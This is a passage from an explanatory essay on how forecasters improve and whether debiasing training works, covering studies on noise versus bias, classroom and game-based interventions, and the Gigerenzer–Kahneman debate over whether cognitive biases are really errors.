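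The forecasters who moved in small steps were already more accurate with their first estimates and had less to correct, so their success doesn't mean that people should shrink their revisions. Those who revised often started out no better than others and improved as they went. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, scores got worse by up to 4%. Making the revisions 20 to 30% larger improved scores, but only by 0.3%. About 65% of people would have scored better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones.

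This suggests that forecasters reacted slightly too little to news, but another test found that they moved too much on average. Conservation of expected evidence limits how much a belief should move in total. If someone starts at 50% and ends in certainty, the squares of all the moves should add up to 0.25 on average. A higher average means that the person is reacting to things that are not evidence. On a measure of this kind, proposed by Augenblick and Rabin, only forecasters who took small steps moved about the right amount. Both results could be true if people swing back and forth over unimportant news but move too little when the news matters.

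The forecasters who revised often and in small steps scored 0.292 on the 0-to-2 scale, against 0.432 for people who made large, rare revisions. About 85% of that gap came from discrimination and very little from calibration. Poor calibration accounted for only 0.023 of even the second group's score. People can improve a score just by becoming less confident, as the example of 95% and 75% shows, but these forecasters had little left to gain that way.

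Training made people's revisions about 12% smaller, although the training materials never told them to make small ones. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the smaller revisions account for 29% of the benefit of training, with a wide range of 9 to 55%. They suspect that people who began from the record of similar cases had a steadier starting point and were less easily swayed by the latest news.

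### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Bias, Information, Noise* that most of the benefit of the project's training came from something other than reduced bias, even though the training was a debiasing exercise.

They explain information, bias and noise with a game in which someone flips a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. Without knowing either flip, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who learns the first flip will say 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails, so these answers vary because of information. A forecaster with a bias, who wrongly thinks that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, will say 36% in every round, which is too high. A third forecaster hears about an unrelated coin and mistakes it for the first flip. This person also says 0% or 50%, and is right on average, but the variation is noise because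 it has nothing to do with the outcome.

For real events, Satopää and colleagues imagine adding up every signal that bears on the outcome. Call the total Z\*, and suppose that the event happens if Z\* is above zero. Each forecaster perceives an imperfect version of the total, Z. Then

bias = average of Z − average of Z\*,

information = covariance of Z and Z\*,

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*.

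Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, so noise is the variation in a forecaster's impressions that is unrelated to the outcome. Nobody can observe Z directly, but with many forecasters and many events, researchers can estimate all three amounts. Satopää and colleagues did this for forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved, then calculated how much each change contributed to better Brier scores.

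| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, for people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Joining a team, for untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Joining a team, for trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters compared with trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Each figure is a percentage of the comparison group's score. For people working alone, nearly nine tenths of the benefit of training came from reducing noise. Teams also reduced bias, perhaps because the project had taught them to question each other. Satopää and colleagues estimate that removing all the remaining noise would cut a typical group's score by about half, and removing all the remaining bias by about a quarter.

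This is less awkward than it looks for a movement that began with a blog called Overcoming Bias, because "bias" has a narrow meaning here. The researchers worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, so bias means a general tendency to expect too much change or too little. Most groups expected too much. Overconfidence counts as noise, because it pushes some forecasts too high and others too low.

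Base-rate neglect can also look like noise. Someone who ignores how common coups are and judges by the details of the latest story will overestimate the risk in one country and underestimate it in another. Psychologists would still call this a cognitive bias, and Satopää and colleagues suggest that training steadied people's forecasts by getting them to begin with base rates. The figures therefore do not show that cognitive biases are unimportant, but they do suggest that a reader who learns a list of biases and corrects each in its known direction will miss much of what goes wrong, because many errors in real forecasts have no constant direction.

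The conclusion depends on a statistical model, and Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that anything the model doesn't describe could be counted as noise. To test the model, they ran a pilot experiment in which people predicted the moves of computer players in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. Some participants saw extra rounds, some saw rounds with a few moves changed at random, and some saw rounds with some cooperative moves changed to betrayals but never the reverse. The model correctly detected the added information, noise and bias.

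People can reduce noise without knowing what caused it. Averaging several independent forecasts cancels much of it, just as drawing a larger sample does. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) found that simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduced bias and made better use of what different people knew. But they used the same model and tournament as the earlier study, so their finding does not independently confirm its result.

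Keeping score publicly can also create bias. In roughly the last ten days before a question resolved, the superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams because their forecasts put the chance of a late surprise too low. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were trying to finish first. A forecaster who believes that an event is 5% likely but reports 0.5% will get a slightly better score 95% of the time and a worse one if the event happens. The false report worsens the expected score slightly, from 0.0475 to 0.0495 on the 0-to-1 scale, but improves the odds of a top place.

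## Whether training makes people less biased

The forecasters in the Good Judgment Project improved after less than an hour of training, mostly because their judgements became less noisy. Other researchers have tried to reduce particular cognitive biases, an effort psychologists call debiasing. There is fairly good evidence that training improves people's scores on tests of bias and some evidence that it improves their judgement on unfamiliar problems. There is hardly any evidence that they make better decisions in their own lives afterwards.

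### Where a technique can interrupt an error

A biased judgement usually develops in stages. A mental shortcut produces an answer, and the person doesn't notice that the shortcut is misleading in this case. They then find reasons to support the answer and act on it. Different debiasing techniques interrupt different stages.

The simplest technique is to teach people the name of a bias and which way it pushes their judgement, so that they might catch the error before making it. Someone who has learned about base-rate neglect might hear about the shy and tidy Steve and stop to ask how common librarians are. But they have to remember to do this unprompted. In Hansen's experiment, the people who learned the painters' names had predicted the bias and still showed it. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, cite many studies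 in which abstract knowledge of biases was not enough to reduce them.

Practice with feedback also targets people's failure to notice their own biases. Trainees make a judgement, find out at once whether it was biased, and try again on a different problem. People rarely get such quick feedback in everyday life.

Considering the opposite means asking why one's first answer might be wrong, which interrupts the one-sided search for reasons. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) describes a computer game that teaches a version of this. In one exercise, a cake made with honey, margarine and brown wheat flour has turned out well, and the player has to test whether the honey was the reason. A player who thinks it was may want to bake with honey again. The game teaches players to replace the honey with sugar and keep the other ingredients,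 because a second good cake would then suggest that the honey was not the reason.

Restating probabilities as frequencies changes how the information is presented before a person makes a judgement. With the medical test for a rare illness, a doctor who hears only the percentages may badly overestimate what a positive result means. If the doctor hears that only one of the 51 people who test positive is sick, the count already includes the base rate. This does not always work, since people still committed the conjunction fallacy when they estimated numbers out of "100 people like Linda".

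Changing the units can help in the same way. Improving a car from 16 to 20 miles per gallon sounds less impressive than improving one from 34 to 50, but it saves 1.25 gallons over 100 miles, while the second saves 0.94. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) cites research in which consumers recognised this more easily when they saw fuel use in gallons per 100 miles.

The remaining approach is to change the procedure instead of the person, so that the error never arises or does no harm. If the judges of a painting never learn who painted it, a famous name cannot sway them.

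### A small average gain

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) collected 54 randomised trials of debiasing in education, with 10,941 participants. The average effect across 41 of the trials was 0.26 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.39. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. At this effect size, the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

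Even this modest gain may be an overestimate. Swaryandini and colleagues judged that every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias, which here means a weakness in design or reporting that could have distorted the result. They also found some risk of publication bias, the tendency of successful trials to be published more often than failures. They concluded that education can reduce cognitive bias on the tasks it targets, but left open whether students gain any deep understanding or use what they learn outside the classroom.

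Some kinds of training seem to work better than others. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an informal account by two of the reviewers, reports that educational games did better than lectures, and courses on several biases did better than courses on one. Overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. Confirmation bias "proved almost impossible to budge", and students who understood it could still look for information that agreed with them. In the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), the psychologist Michael Noetel, who worked on the review, likewise says that hands-on practice with feedback is more effective than lessons that only explain what bias is.

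These comparisons are less reliable than the overall average. Each trial randomly assigned students to the training, but the trials themselves were not randomly assigned to use games. The trials with games may also have run longer or tested biases that are easier to shift.

### A semester of practice

Much larger gains appear in Bishop, Feltz and Conway, in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*. They compared 113 American undergraduates in two critical-thinking classes with 284 in three other introductory philosophy classes. The critical-thinking classes taught five rules:

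- Do not infer a cause from a correlation alone.
- Expect extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.
- Ignore costs that you can no longer recover (sunk costs).
- Compare an option with the best alternative (its opportunity cost).
- Do not expect chance events to even out, as a gambler does who thinks that tails is due after a run of heads.

The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case. The one for opportunity costs was about a person who may choose one of three envelopes, opens the first, finds $5 and takes it without looking in the others. Students easily saw the mistake and agreed to the rule. For the rest of the semester they worked on harder problems, with different rules mixed together so that they had to work out which one applied. When someone missed a case, the teacher reminded them of the rule they had accepted, perhaps by asking whether the case was like the envelopes.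 Bishop and colleagues think that people often already know the right rule but fail to recognise where it applies.

On the test, students read some facts and a conclusion, then rated how much reason the facts gave to accept the conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). In one item, the facts were that crime in Moldova fell by 3% in the two years after a new law, and the conclusion was that the law had reduced crime. All the arguments in the table are bad, so lower ratings are better.

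| Rule | Trained, before | Trained, end of semester | Others, end of semester | Trained, 16 months later | Others, 16 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation and cause | 4.34 | 2.73 | 4.65 | 3.39 | 4.98 |
| Extreme results | 4.52 | 2.04 | 4.96 | 3.18 | 4.25 |
| Sunk costs | 5.37 | 1.41 | 5.55 | 1.86 | 4.17 |
| Opportunity costs | 5.38 | 2.24 | 5.65 | 2.32 | 4.95 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 2.19 | 2.15 | 2.66 | 1.86 | 2.52 |

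The training made no clear difference to the gambler's fallacy, but students had already rejected that argument fairly firmly before the course. Bishop and colleagues suspect that the question was too easy, so this exception is poor evidence that training doesn't reduce the fallacy.

Students chose their own courses, so this was not a randomised trial. The two groups began with similar scores, so differences in initial ability cannot easily explain why only one improved. However, students who sign up for a critical-thinking class may be keener to learn what it teaches. Since only two classes had the training, an unusually good teacher could also account for some of the gain.

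The test itself is a bigger worry, because it had only one question for each rule and used the same questions at the start and end of the semester. One of the researchers had also taught the trained classes, and after months of work on sunk costs, a student would know what answer the teacher wanted. A follow-up 16 months later used new questions in the same format, but only 28 of the trained students and 66 of the others answered them. On the rule about extreme results, the gap between the groups fell from 2.9 points at the end of the semester to 1.1 at the follow-up. Some of that drop may be due to the change in question or respondents.

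Bishop and colleagues checked whether the course had simply made students reject everything. They included two reasonable arguments, and at the end of the semester the trained students rated these almost as highly as before. After 16 months, the trained students gave one of these arguments an average rating of 5.57, compared with 6.27 from the other students, so the course may have made them slightly too sceptical, or perhaps suitably cautious.

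### An hour or less

Morewedge and colleagues tested training much shorter than a semester. In two experiments, they randomly assigned people to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character when their situation explains it better. The second covered anchoring, judgement by representativeness, and the assumption that other people think and feel as we do. Players of the first game searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that tended to elicit the biases. After each level, they learned how biased they had been and did more exercises.

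| Average reduction in bias score | Game, same day | Game, follow-up | Video, same day | Video, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (follow-up after 8 weeks) | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment (follow-up after 12 weeks) | 32% | 24% | 26% | 19% |

The videos were better at teaching people to recognise the biases and tell them apart. In the first experiment, viewers' scores on a 100-point test of this knowledge rose from 35 to 69 the same day, and players' scores rose from 36 to 59. Yet the players afterwards committed fewer of the biases than the viewers did. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that being able to name a bias is not the same as avoiding it. The result doesn't prove that feedback made the difference, because the game also took twice as long as the video.

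Some of the people who ran these experiments had also made the games, though independent analysts confirmed the results. A greater weakness is that the experiments had no untrained group, so the reductions in the table include whatever people gain from taking similar tests several times. Korteling and colleagues describe an experiment by Rhodes and others in which people who had watched a video unrelated to bias were less biased eight weeks later, though they had improved less than people who played the games.

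The same caution applies to Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*. They tested 56 analysts, more than half of those who assess national risks such as floods and terrorism for one European government, and 116 master's students. Both groups answered questions before and after a session of about 40 minutes, with a short lecture and a group exercise. Confirmation bias fell by a similar amount in both groups, but there was no untrained group for comparison, and the second test came straight after the training. The analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions, on average. Before the training, they had already been less biased than the students, even on questions unrelated to their work, which Heerma van Voss and colleagues had not expected.

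These results are hard to reconcile with the report that training hardly reduces confirmation bias. The lack of untrained comparison groups may explain part of the difference, and the narrowness of the tests may explain another part. The tests mostly had people choose the evidence that would best check a rule or a suspected cause, and people can learn a procedure for that. Someone who has learned it may still read only the newspapers that agree with her. Korteling and colleagues similarly suggest that this kind of training may teach a "trick" without changing the wider habit.

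### Whether the gains last and transfer

Korteling and colleagues looked for studies that tested people at least two weeks after training, or that measured their behaviour in a realistic situation unlike the training without telling them it was a test of bias. Of 52 articles, 12 qualified. Eleven of those tested games or videos, mostly on the same six biases, which matter to intelligence analysts. Most of the games still had some effect after 8 to 12 weeks. Only one of the 12 articles properly tested whether the training transferred to a new setting. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence that debiasing substantially improves people's decisions in real life.

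They also gave a theoretical reason to expect little transfer. In their view, many biases come from the way networks of neurons work and from habits that helped our ancestors survive, so a course cannot remove them. That may be right, but a course could be useful even if the biases remain. A person who still feels that Linda must be a feminist can get the question right by remembering the rule about combinations. For this to help in practice, people have to remember the rule when the problem looks different.

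Since that review, the best evidence has come from Spanish schools. In *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024) worked with 1,668 pupils in 40 schools and randomly chose which classes had the training before the test. Instructors gave pupils a metal ring that supposedly improved mental and physical performance, and had them do exercises that seemed to confirm it. Ninety per cent thought the ring worked at least a little. The instructors then revealed that it did nothing and explained how a fair comparison would have shown this.

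Afterwards the pupils played doctors deciding which of 40 patients should get a new drug. In one version of the task, 75% of patients recovered whether they took the drug or not. Pupils without the training gave it to about 26 patients, so they would typically have seen about 20 recoveries with the drug and 10 without it, which made it easy to credit the drug. Trained pupils gave it to about 21 patients, which made the comparison easier, and they rated the useless drug as less effective, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations. When a drug did work, trained pupils recognised it about as well as the others.

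Six months later, 257 pupils who had taken the workshop did a task about injections that might make evil aliens harmless. They were still less likely to believe that a useless injection worked than 96 pupils at the same schools whose classes had not taken the workshop. The difference was 0.27, a little over half the original effect. The story was new to the workshop pupils, but the underlying problem was the same, and they did the task in a supervised school lesson.

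Korteling and colleagues accepted one study, by Sellier and colleagues, as a real test of transfer. In that study, 290 business students in Paris solved a case in class, with no sign that it was connected to the detective game their school had offered them. The case, based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, put each student in charge of a racing team and asked whether to enter a race on a cold day. A graph of past engine failures seemed inconclusive, but a student who compared it with a second graph, of races without a failure, would see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. Among students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had.

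The training therefore seems to have changed the decision of about 13 students in 100. This is a relative drop of 19%, which Korteling and colleagues mistook for the share of students who showed any transfer. (Some copies of the article give 29%, which does not match its own percentages.) Students who had played the game about six weeks or more earlier did not do significantly worse than those who had played it 11 days earlier.

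This was not a randomised trial either, because students picked their own training dates. Those who trained before the case scored somewhat higher on a short test of reflective thinking, but the effect remained after adjusting for this. Sellier and colleagues also compared only the 50 students who had trained within a day before or after the case, since they should have been more alike. The gap was larger, 50% against 86%, but with so few students the true gap could be anywhere from 6 to 54 percentage points.

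The students' written reasons suggest how the training helped. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07. They gave hardly any more arguments against it, although considering the opposite should produce more of these. But people may write down reasons after they have decided, so this is weak evidence about how they thought.

The educational psychologist John Sweller doubts that general training of this kind can work. He told EducationHQ that people can think critically about something because they know a lot about it. Morewedge and colleagues support this view when they note that weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge, which suggests that skill in one field often doesn't transfer to others. Still, a lesson about rings and cold remedies helped the Spanish pupils with a problem about alien mutations,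 which they knew nothing about. A general rule seems to carry over when people can see that a new problem has the same structure as the ones they learned from, and knowledge of the subject probably helps them see it.

### Decisions in everyday life

The racing decision in the Paris study was hypothetical, and none of these trials checked whether people later chose better jobs or gave up failing projects sooner. The closest evidence in Korteling and colleagues' review is an experiment by Aczel and others, who asked people four weeks after training whether they remembered deciding anything differently because of it. Of those who had practised spotting the same statistical error in different situations, 58% said yes, compared with 32% of those who had only learned about the errors and how to avoid them. People who have just taken a course have an obvious reason to say it helped, although that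 applies to both groups.

Teaching in medicine has a similar gap. Thompson et al. (2023) reviewed courses on bias for health students and found that teachers assessed learning mainly by tests and personal reflection, and rarely in real settings. Morewedge and colleagues note that less biased decision makers are less likely to misuse alcohol and drugs, but this is a correlation. Under the first of Bishop's rules, we should not conclude from it that a course in debiasing would reduce such misuse.

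Changes to procedures have a better record on real outcomes, partly because researchers can count what people do. In one study that Morewedge and colleagues cite, university employees were 36% more likely to get a flu vaccination when the university emailed them an appointment they could cancel than when it emailed a link to schedule one. The change didn't require employees to become more rational, because those who did nothing still had an appointment.

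Changes of procedure can also go wrong. When Israeli nurseries introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price for extra childcare. A change of procedure also usually helps with only one kind of decision, made in a place where someone else has arranged the options, and is little use to a person deciding alone whether to believe an argument.

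## Objections to treating biases as errors to be removed

Every study of debiasing assumes that psychologists can tell a biased answer from a reasonable one, and that people would be better off giving fewer biased answers. Some critics who understand the rationalists' project well reject one of these assumptions. A few of their objections would change what rationalists should aim at, but most would only change which errors they should try to correct.

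The psychologist Keith Stanovich uses the name Meliorists for people who think that human reasoning is worse than it could be and that people can improve it. Most rationalists agree with them. He calls their opponents Panglossians, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything is for the best. Panglossians assume that people reason about as well as anyone could, and when experimental results conflict with this, they look for a fault in the experiment. Between the two are the Apologists, who admit that people often give poor answers but blame limits of memory and knowledge. They call an answer irrational only if the person could have done better.

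In Quillette's *The Need for Rationality in a Hostile World* (2021), a review of a book by Steven Pinker, Stanovich compares the consequences of being wrong. People miss a chance to reason better if the Panglossians are wrong, and waste effort on corrections they didn't need if the Meliorists are. Stanovich used to be a firm Meliorist but says he has since moved some way towards the other camps.

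### Whether the answers are really wrong

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has criticised the heuristics and biases program since the 1980s. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), he argues that psychologists pick a rule of probability, invent a story to go with it, and mark people wrong for breaking the rule. Many statisticians, known as frequentists, define probability as how often something happens over a long run of repeated events. On their view, a single case, such as whether one particular woman is a bank teller, has no probability, so no answer about its probability can be wrong. Gigerenzer objects to marking people by a standard that serious statisticians reject, though he doesn't ask everyone to become a frequentist.

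Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, answered that this would excuse far too much. Someone who gives a 99% probability both to an event and to its not happening has surely made a mistake. They added that a person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and that most people would call denying this an error. Gigerenzer replied that a sensible person might well say "within a week" about a patient close to death, taking the choice to be between next week and the rest of the year. That person is answering a different question, so the rule still holds, though the example does show that wording can mislead people.

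The frequentist argument also doesn't apply to the dice game. Most students bet real money on a sequence of rolls that contained a shorter, and therefore more likely, sequence. Dice rolls are repeated events, and over many games the longer sequence would win less often.

Gigerenzer's point about wording is better. He notes that dictionaries give "plausible" as one meaning of "probable", and it is plausible that Linda is a feminist bank teller. Studies he cites suggest that 20 to 50% of people take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist, and that another 10 to 20% read the longer statement as "if Linda is a bank teller, then she is a feminist". Working out what a speaker means is intelligent, and an experimenter who ignores it will count some good answers as errors. But Tversky and Kahneman had ruled out one of these readings with their "whether or not" wording, and most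 people still made the mistake.

### What happens when people count

Gigerenzer's main evidence is that people do much better when they think in whole numbers. If an experimenter asks how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, the share of respondents who commit the conjunction fallacy falls from about 85% to 20% or less.

Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that they had found this effect themselves. When they asked for percentages in a question about men over 55 and heart attacks, 65% of people committed the fallacy. When they asked for the number of men out of 100, only 25% did, and reversing the order of the questions cut this to 11%. They thought that counting helps people notice that one group is part of the other. If so, counting should help only people who answer both questions, because people who hear about only one group can't compare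 the two.

To test this, they asked Stanford students how many of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. Of 36 students who estimated both numbers, 64% gave answers that obeyed the rule. Two other groups, of 33 and 31 students, each estimated only one of the numbers. Their median answers were "13–20" for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers.

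Gigerenzer replied that nobody in the separate groups had contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky had already answered this objection by comparing their experiment to a drug trial, where no patient takes both drugs but researchers can still learn which one works better. They seem to be right, and Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later found the same pattern in more than a thousand people. Counting helps people catch the error, but they still tend to judge by resemblance.

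The dispute over base rates ended more evenly. Gigerenzer had repeated the experiment that used descriptions of engineers and lawyers, but let participants draw the descriptions from an urn themselves so they could see that the sampling was random. He reported that base-rate neglect largely disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky noted that his participants' answers were still off by 6.6 to 15.5 percentage points, always in the direction that judging by resemblance would predict. They also conceded that people generally give base rates too little weight rather than ignoring them, a milder claim than many popular accounts make.

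On overconfidence, the two sides mostly disagreed about how to describe the same facts. In one study that Kahneman and Tversky cite, students got 72% of their answers right. They were overconfident about single answers, with an average confidence of 81%, but underconfident about the whole test, estimating that they had got 63% right.

Gigerenzer takes such results to show that overconfidence comes from asking about single cases. Kahneman and Tversky say that the two questions bring different things to mind. In their terms, a student judging one answer takes the inside view and thinks of the reasons for it, while a student judging the whole test takes the outside view and thinks about how hard it was and how such tests usually go. Kahneman and Tversky insist that confidence in single cases still matters. A patient whose surgeon is "99% confident" of her recovery would be upset to learn that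 he is right only 75% of the time when he is that confident.

Gigerenzer also complained that the heuristics are too vague to explain anything. Psychologists credit representativeness when people ignore base rates and anchoring when they rely on them too much. Kahneman and Tversky answered that resemblance is measurable, since one group can rank occupations by how well they fit a person while another ranks them by probability. That is a fair defence of representativeness, but it doesn't predict which heuristic people will use. Gigerenzer's complaint is about the explanation of the errors, though, and an answer can be wrong even if nobody knows what caused it.

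### How far the critics share the aim

Gigerenzer is much less Panglossian in practice than this dispute suggests. Sosis and Bishop (2013), in *Rationality*, describe a study in which 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School tried the problem of the rare illness, where a positive test means only about a 2% chance of being ill. Almost half answered 95%, and only 18% answered correctly. (The question left out how often the test detects the illness, but studies that included this had similar results.)

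In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) says he has taught about 1,000 gynaecologists, roughly 80% of whom did not know what a positive mammogram meant for a woman's chance of having breast cancer. After an hour of learning to restate the figures as numbers of women, almost all understood. So he agrees that the doctors were wrong and could learn to do better. He disagrees with Kahneman about why they were wrong and how hard it is to teach them, and he prefers teaching people to having governments steer them. If he is right, some of what rationalists count as errors are not errors and the rest are easier to correct, but reasoning better is still the aim.

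Some philosophers make the more radical argument that people in general cannot be irrational, which would end the project if it were correct. Sosa and Galloway compare rationality to height. We call people short when they are shorter than most other people, so people in general cannot be short, and the same would hold for irrationality. Sosis and Bishop reply that reasoning may be more like playing the saxophone. Most people who try it play badly, and being no worse than most does not make someone a good player. The argument is about the word "irrational", and a doctor who stops using that word still has to tell patients correctly what their mammograms mean.

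### Judging by success instead of by rules

Gigerenzer's alternative is ecological rationality, the view that a way of thinking is rational if it works well in the conditions where people use it, whether or not it follows the rules of logic and probability. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of scissors because studying one without the other can't explain how they work together.

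Gigerenzer argues that probability theory is the right tool only for what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, such as lotteries, where a person knows every possible outcome. Someone launching a new product cannot list all the things that might happen, let alone assign each one a probability.

He also asks whether breaking the rules does people any harm. He and two colleagues searched more than a thousand articles on supposed biases for evidence that the biases made people poorer, less healthy or shorter-lived, and found none. For example, theorists warn that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could pay for one swap after another until they run out of money. More than 100 studies had reported circular preferences, but none showed anyone losing money this way.

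That should worry anyone who promises that debiasing will improve people's lives. But the experiments could hardly have found such harm. Gigerenzer himself complains that Kahneman and Tversky replaced long experiments with questionnaires that take a few minutes, and such a questionnaire can't show whether its participants grow poorer. Experiments that do measure harm can find it. For example, the students who bet on the longer dice sequence reduced their chance of winning $25.

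Stanovich replies more generally in his review that shortcuts work well in what he calls a benign environment, which contains useful cues and nobody trying to exploit them. In a hostile environment, the cues are missing or misleading, or someone has arranged them for profit. A shop that offers an extended warranty on a $150 gadget is counting on customers to act on a quick feeling of unease. A patient whose insurance company refuses to pay for an operation has to argue in terms of the company's rules, because it will apply them whatever the patient's story. Critics complain that laboratory problems are unlike real life, but Stanovich thinks life "is becoming more like the tests".

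Both men could be right about different situations, and Stanovich says the camps disagree mainly about how often the modern world is hostile. Ecological rationality would change the aim of someone who wanted to obey the laws of probability for their own sake, but Yudkowsky valued the laws because he thought they led to accurate beliefs and helped people achieve their goals.

### When a biased estimate is more accurate

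Even someone who cares only about accuracy may do better with a biased method. Suppose the true value of something is 10, and a person takes one reading from an instrument with no bias and a variance of 25. The expected squared error is 25. Now suppose the person has a rough guess of 8 and moves the reading halfway towards it. The average estimate becomes 9, so the bias is −1. Halving every deviation cuts the variance to a quarter, 6.25. The expected squared error is

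(−1)² + 6.25 = 7.25,

which is less than a third of what it was.

The gain depends on how accurate the guess is and how much data the person has. The table shows the expected squared error when the person averages several readings and then either keeps that average or moves it halfway towards a guess.

| Number of readings | No adjustment | Halfway to a guess of 8 | Halfway to a guess of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
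| 1 | 25 | 7.25 | 31.25 |
| 19 | 1.32 | 1.33 | 25.33 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 25.06 |

With one reading, moving the estimate halfway toward the guess helps as long as the guess is within about 8.7 of the truth. With 19 readings, doing so slightly hurts accuracy even with the good guess, because the average of the readings is already accurate and extra readings don't reduce the bias the guess introduces.

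Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in 2009 that this is why simple heuristics often work. Their favourite example is a rule called take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person checks clues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, such as whether each city has a top-league football team. The person stops at the first clue that favours one city and chooses that city. If no clue does, the person guesses.

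The usual statistical method, linear regression, gives every clue a weight and adds up the weighted clues. It estimates the weights from past cases, and with few cases the estimates will be erratic. Take-the-best throws away information, which biases it, but it has less to estimate and so less variance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reports that take-the-best predicted new cases better than regression across many data sets, particularly when there were few past cases to learn from.

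Sometimes the ignored clues could not have changed the answer. If four clues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the first outweighs the other three together, so someone who stops there will give the same answer as someone who adds them all. Gigerenzer's group proved that no linear method can beat take-the-best when the weights fall steeply enough.

Critics reply that a person using take-the-best must already know which clues are most reliable, and working that out may be the hardest part. They also point out that the early contests left out modern machine-learning methods, which did as well as take-the-best when other researchers tried them. Gigerenzer answers that in later contests, simple rules matched or beat advanced methods on some data sets. These results show that simple rules can win, but not how often they do on the problems people actually face.

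This arithmetic is consistent with the rationalists' theory. A Bayesian who expected the true value to be about 8, give or take 5, would move a single reading exactly halfway toward 8, because the guess is a prior. A truth-seeker wants to reduce total error, and statistical bias is only one part of that. The arithmetic is therefore an objection to the slogan "reduce bias", which Yudkowsky had already rejected as a goal. It also fits the finding that forecasters improved mostly by becoming less noisy.

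The bias-variance tradeoff doesn't make every cognitive bias useful. Anyone who defends a bias on these grounds has to show that it reduces error from variance by more than the error it adds. Judging someone more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller can't meet that test, because a combination is never more probable than either of its parts.

People sometimes introduce a bias deliberately. Adrian Tschoegl, who had trained as an infantry officer, gives an example in a comment on Econlib (2007). A soldier walking through a wood to a particular point on a road will drift a little to one side, so when he reaches the road he won't know which way to turn. He therefore aims well to the left of the point and turns right at the road. If he typically drifts about 100 metres and aims 200 metres to the left, turning right will be correct about 98% of the time. But the soldier knows the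 size and direction of his error and corrects for it at the end, whereas people usually don't know the size or direction of their cognitive biases.

### The cost of thinking

Savage raised a problem for his own theory in 1967. The theory requires people to believe everything that follows from what they know, so someone who had to bet on a distant digit of π would have to calculate it, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. A theory of how real people should think has to account for the time and effort that thinking takes.

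The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths build this cost into the standard. In their account, which they call resource rationality, people should use the mental strategy with the highest value of

expected benefit of the decision − cost of the time and thought it takes.

The effort of thinking could excuse a bias such as anchoring. Suppose a person's starting point, or anchor, is 40 units too low and each round of thought halves the remaining error. The first round removes 20 units of error, the second 10 and the third 5. If the effort of each round is as undesirable as 6 units of error, the person should stop after the second, still 10 units too low, because the third would remove only 5. An experimenter would see estimates that stay too close to the anchor and call this a bias, but the person has made the best tradeoff between error and effort.

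If this explanation is right, people should adjust further when accuracy is worth more to them. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with the wheel of fortune, payment for accuracy did not reduce the anchoring effect. This counts against the idea that people stopped because more thought wasn't worth the trouble, at least in that case. Almost any error also looks reasonable if one assumes that avoiding it would have taken enough time or effort, so the time and effort need to be measured independently.

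The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised a related criticism in *In What Sense Is "Overcoming Bias" a Good Goal?* (2008), though he says he was responding to the blog's name and not to its posts. He distinguishes biases that are simply leanings towards some view from those that stop people achieving their goals, and considers only the second kind bad. He argues that a brain with limited power needs many biases of the first kind to learn anything in one lifetime, and that examining them takes time away from pursuing its goals.

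Goertzel accepts that a mind with vast computing power should use probability theory. He thinks ordinary people should also use it when a question depends on a few clear pieces of data, as professional gamblers do. But he doubts that it helps much with knowledge people have picked up from long experience and cannot put into words. A person whose habits of that kind have gone wrong might do better to seek a wider range of experiences than to analyse the habits.

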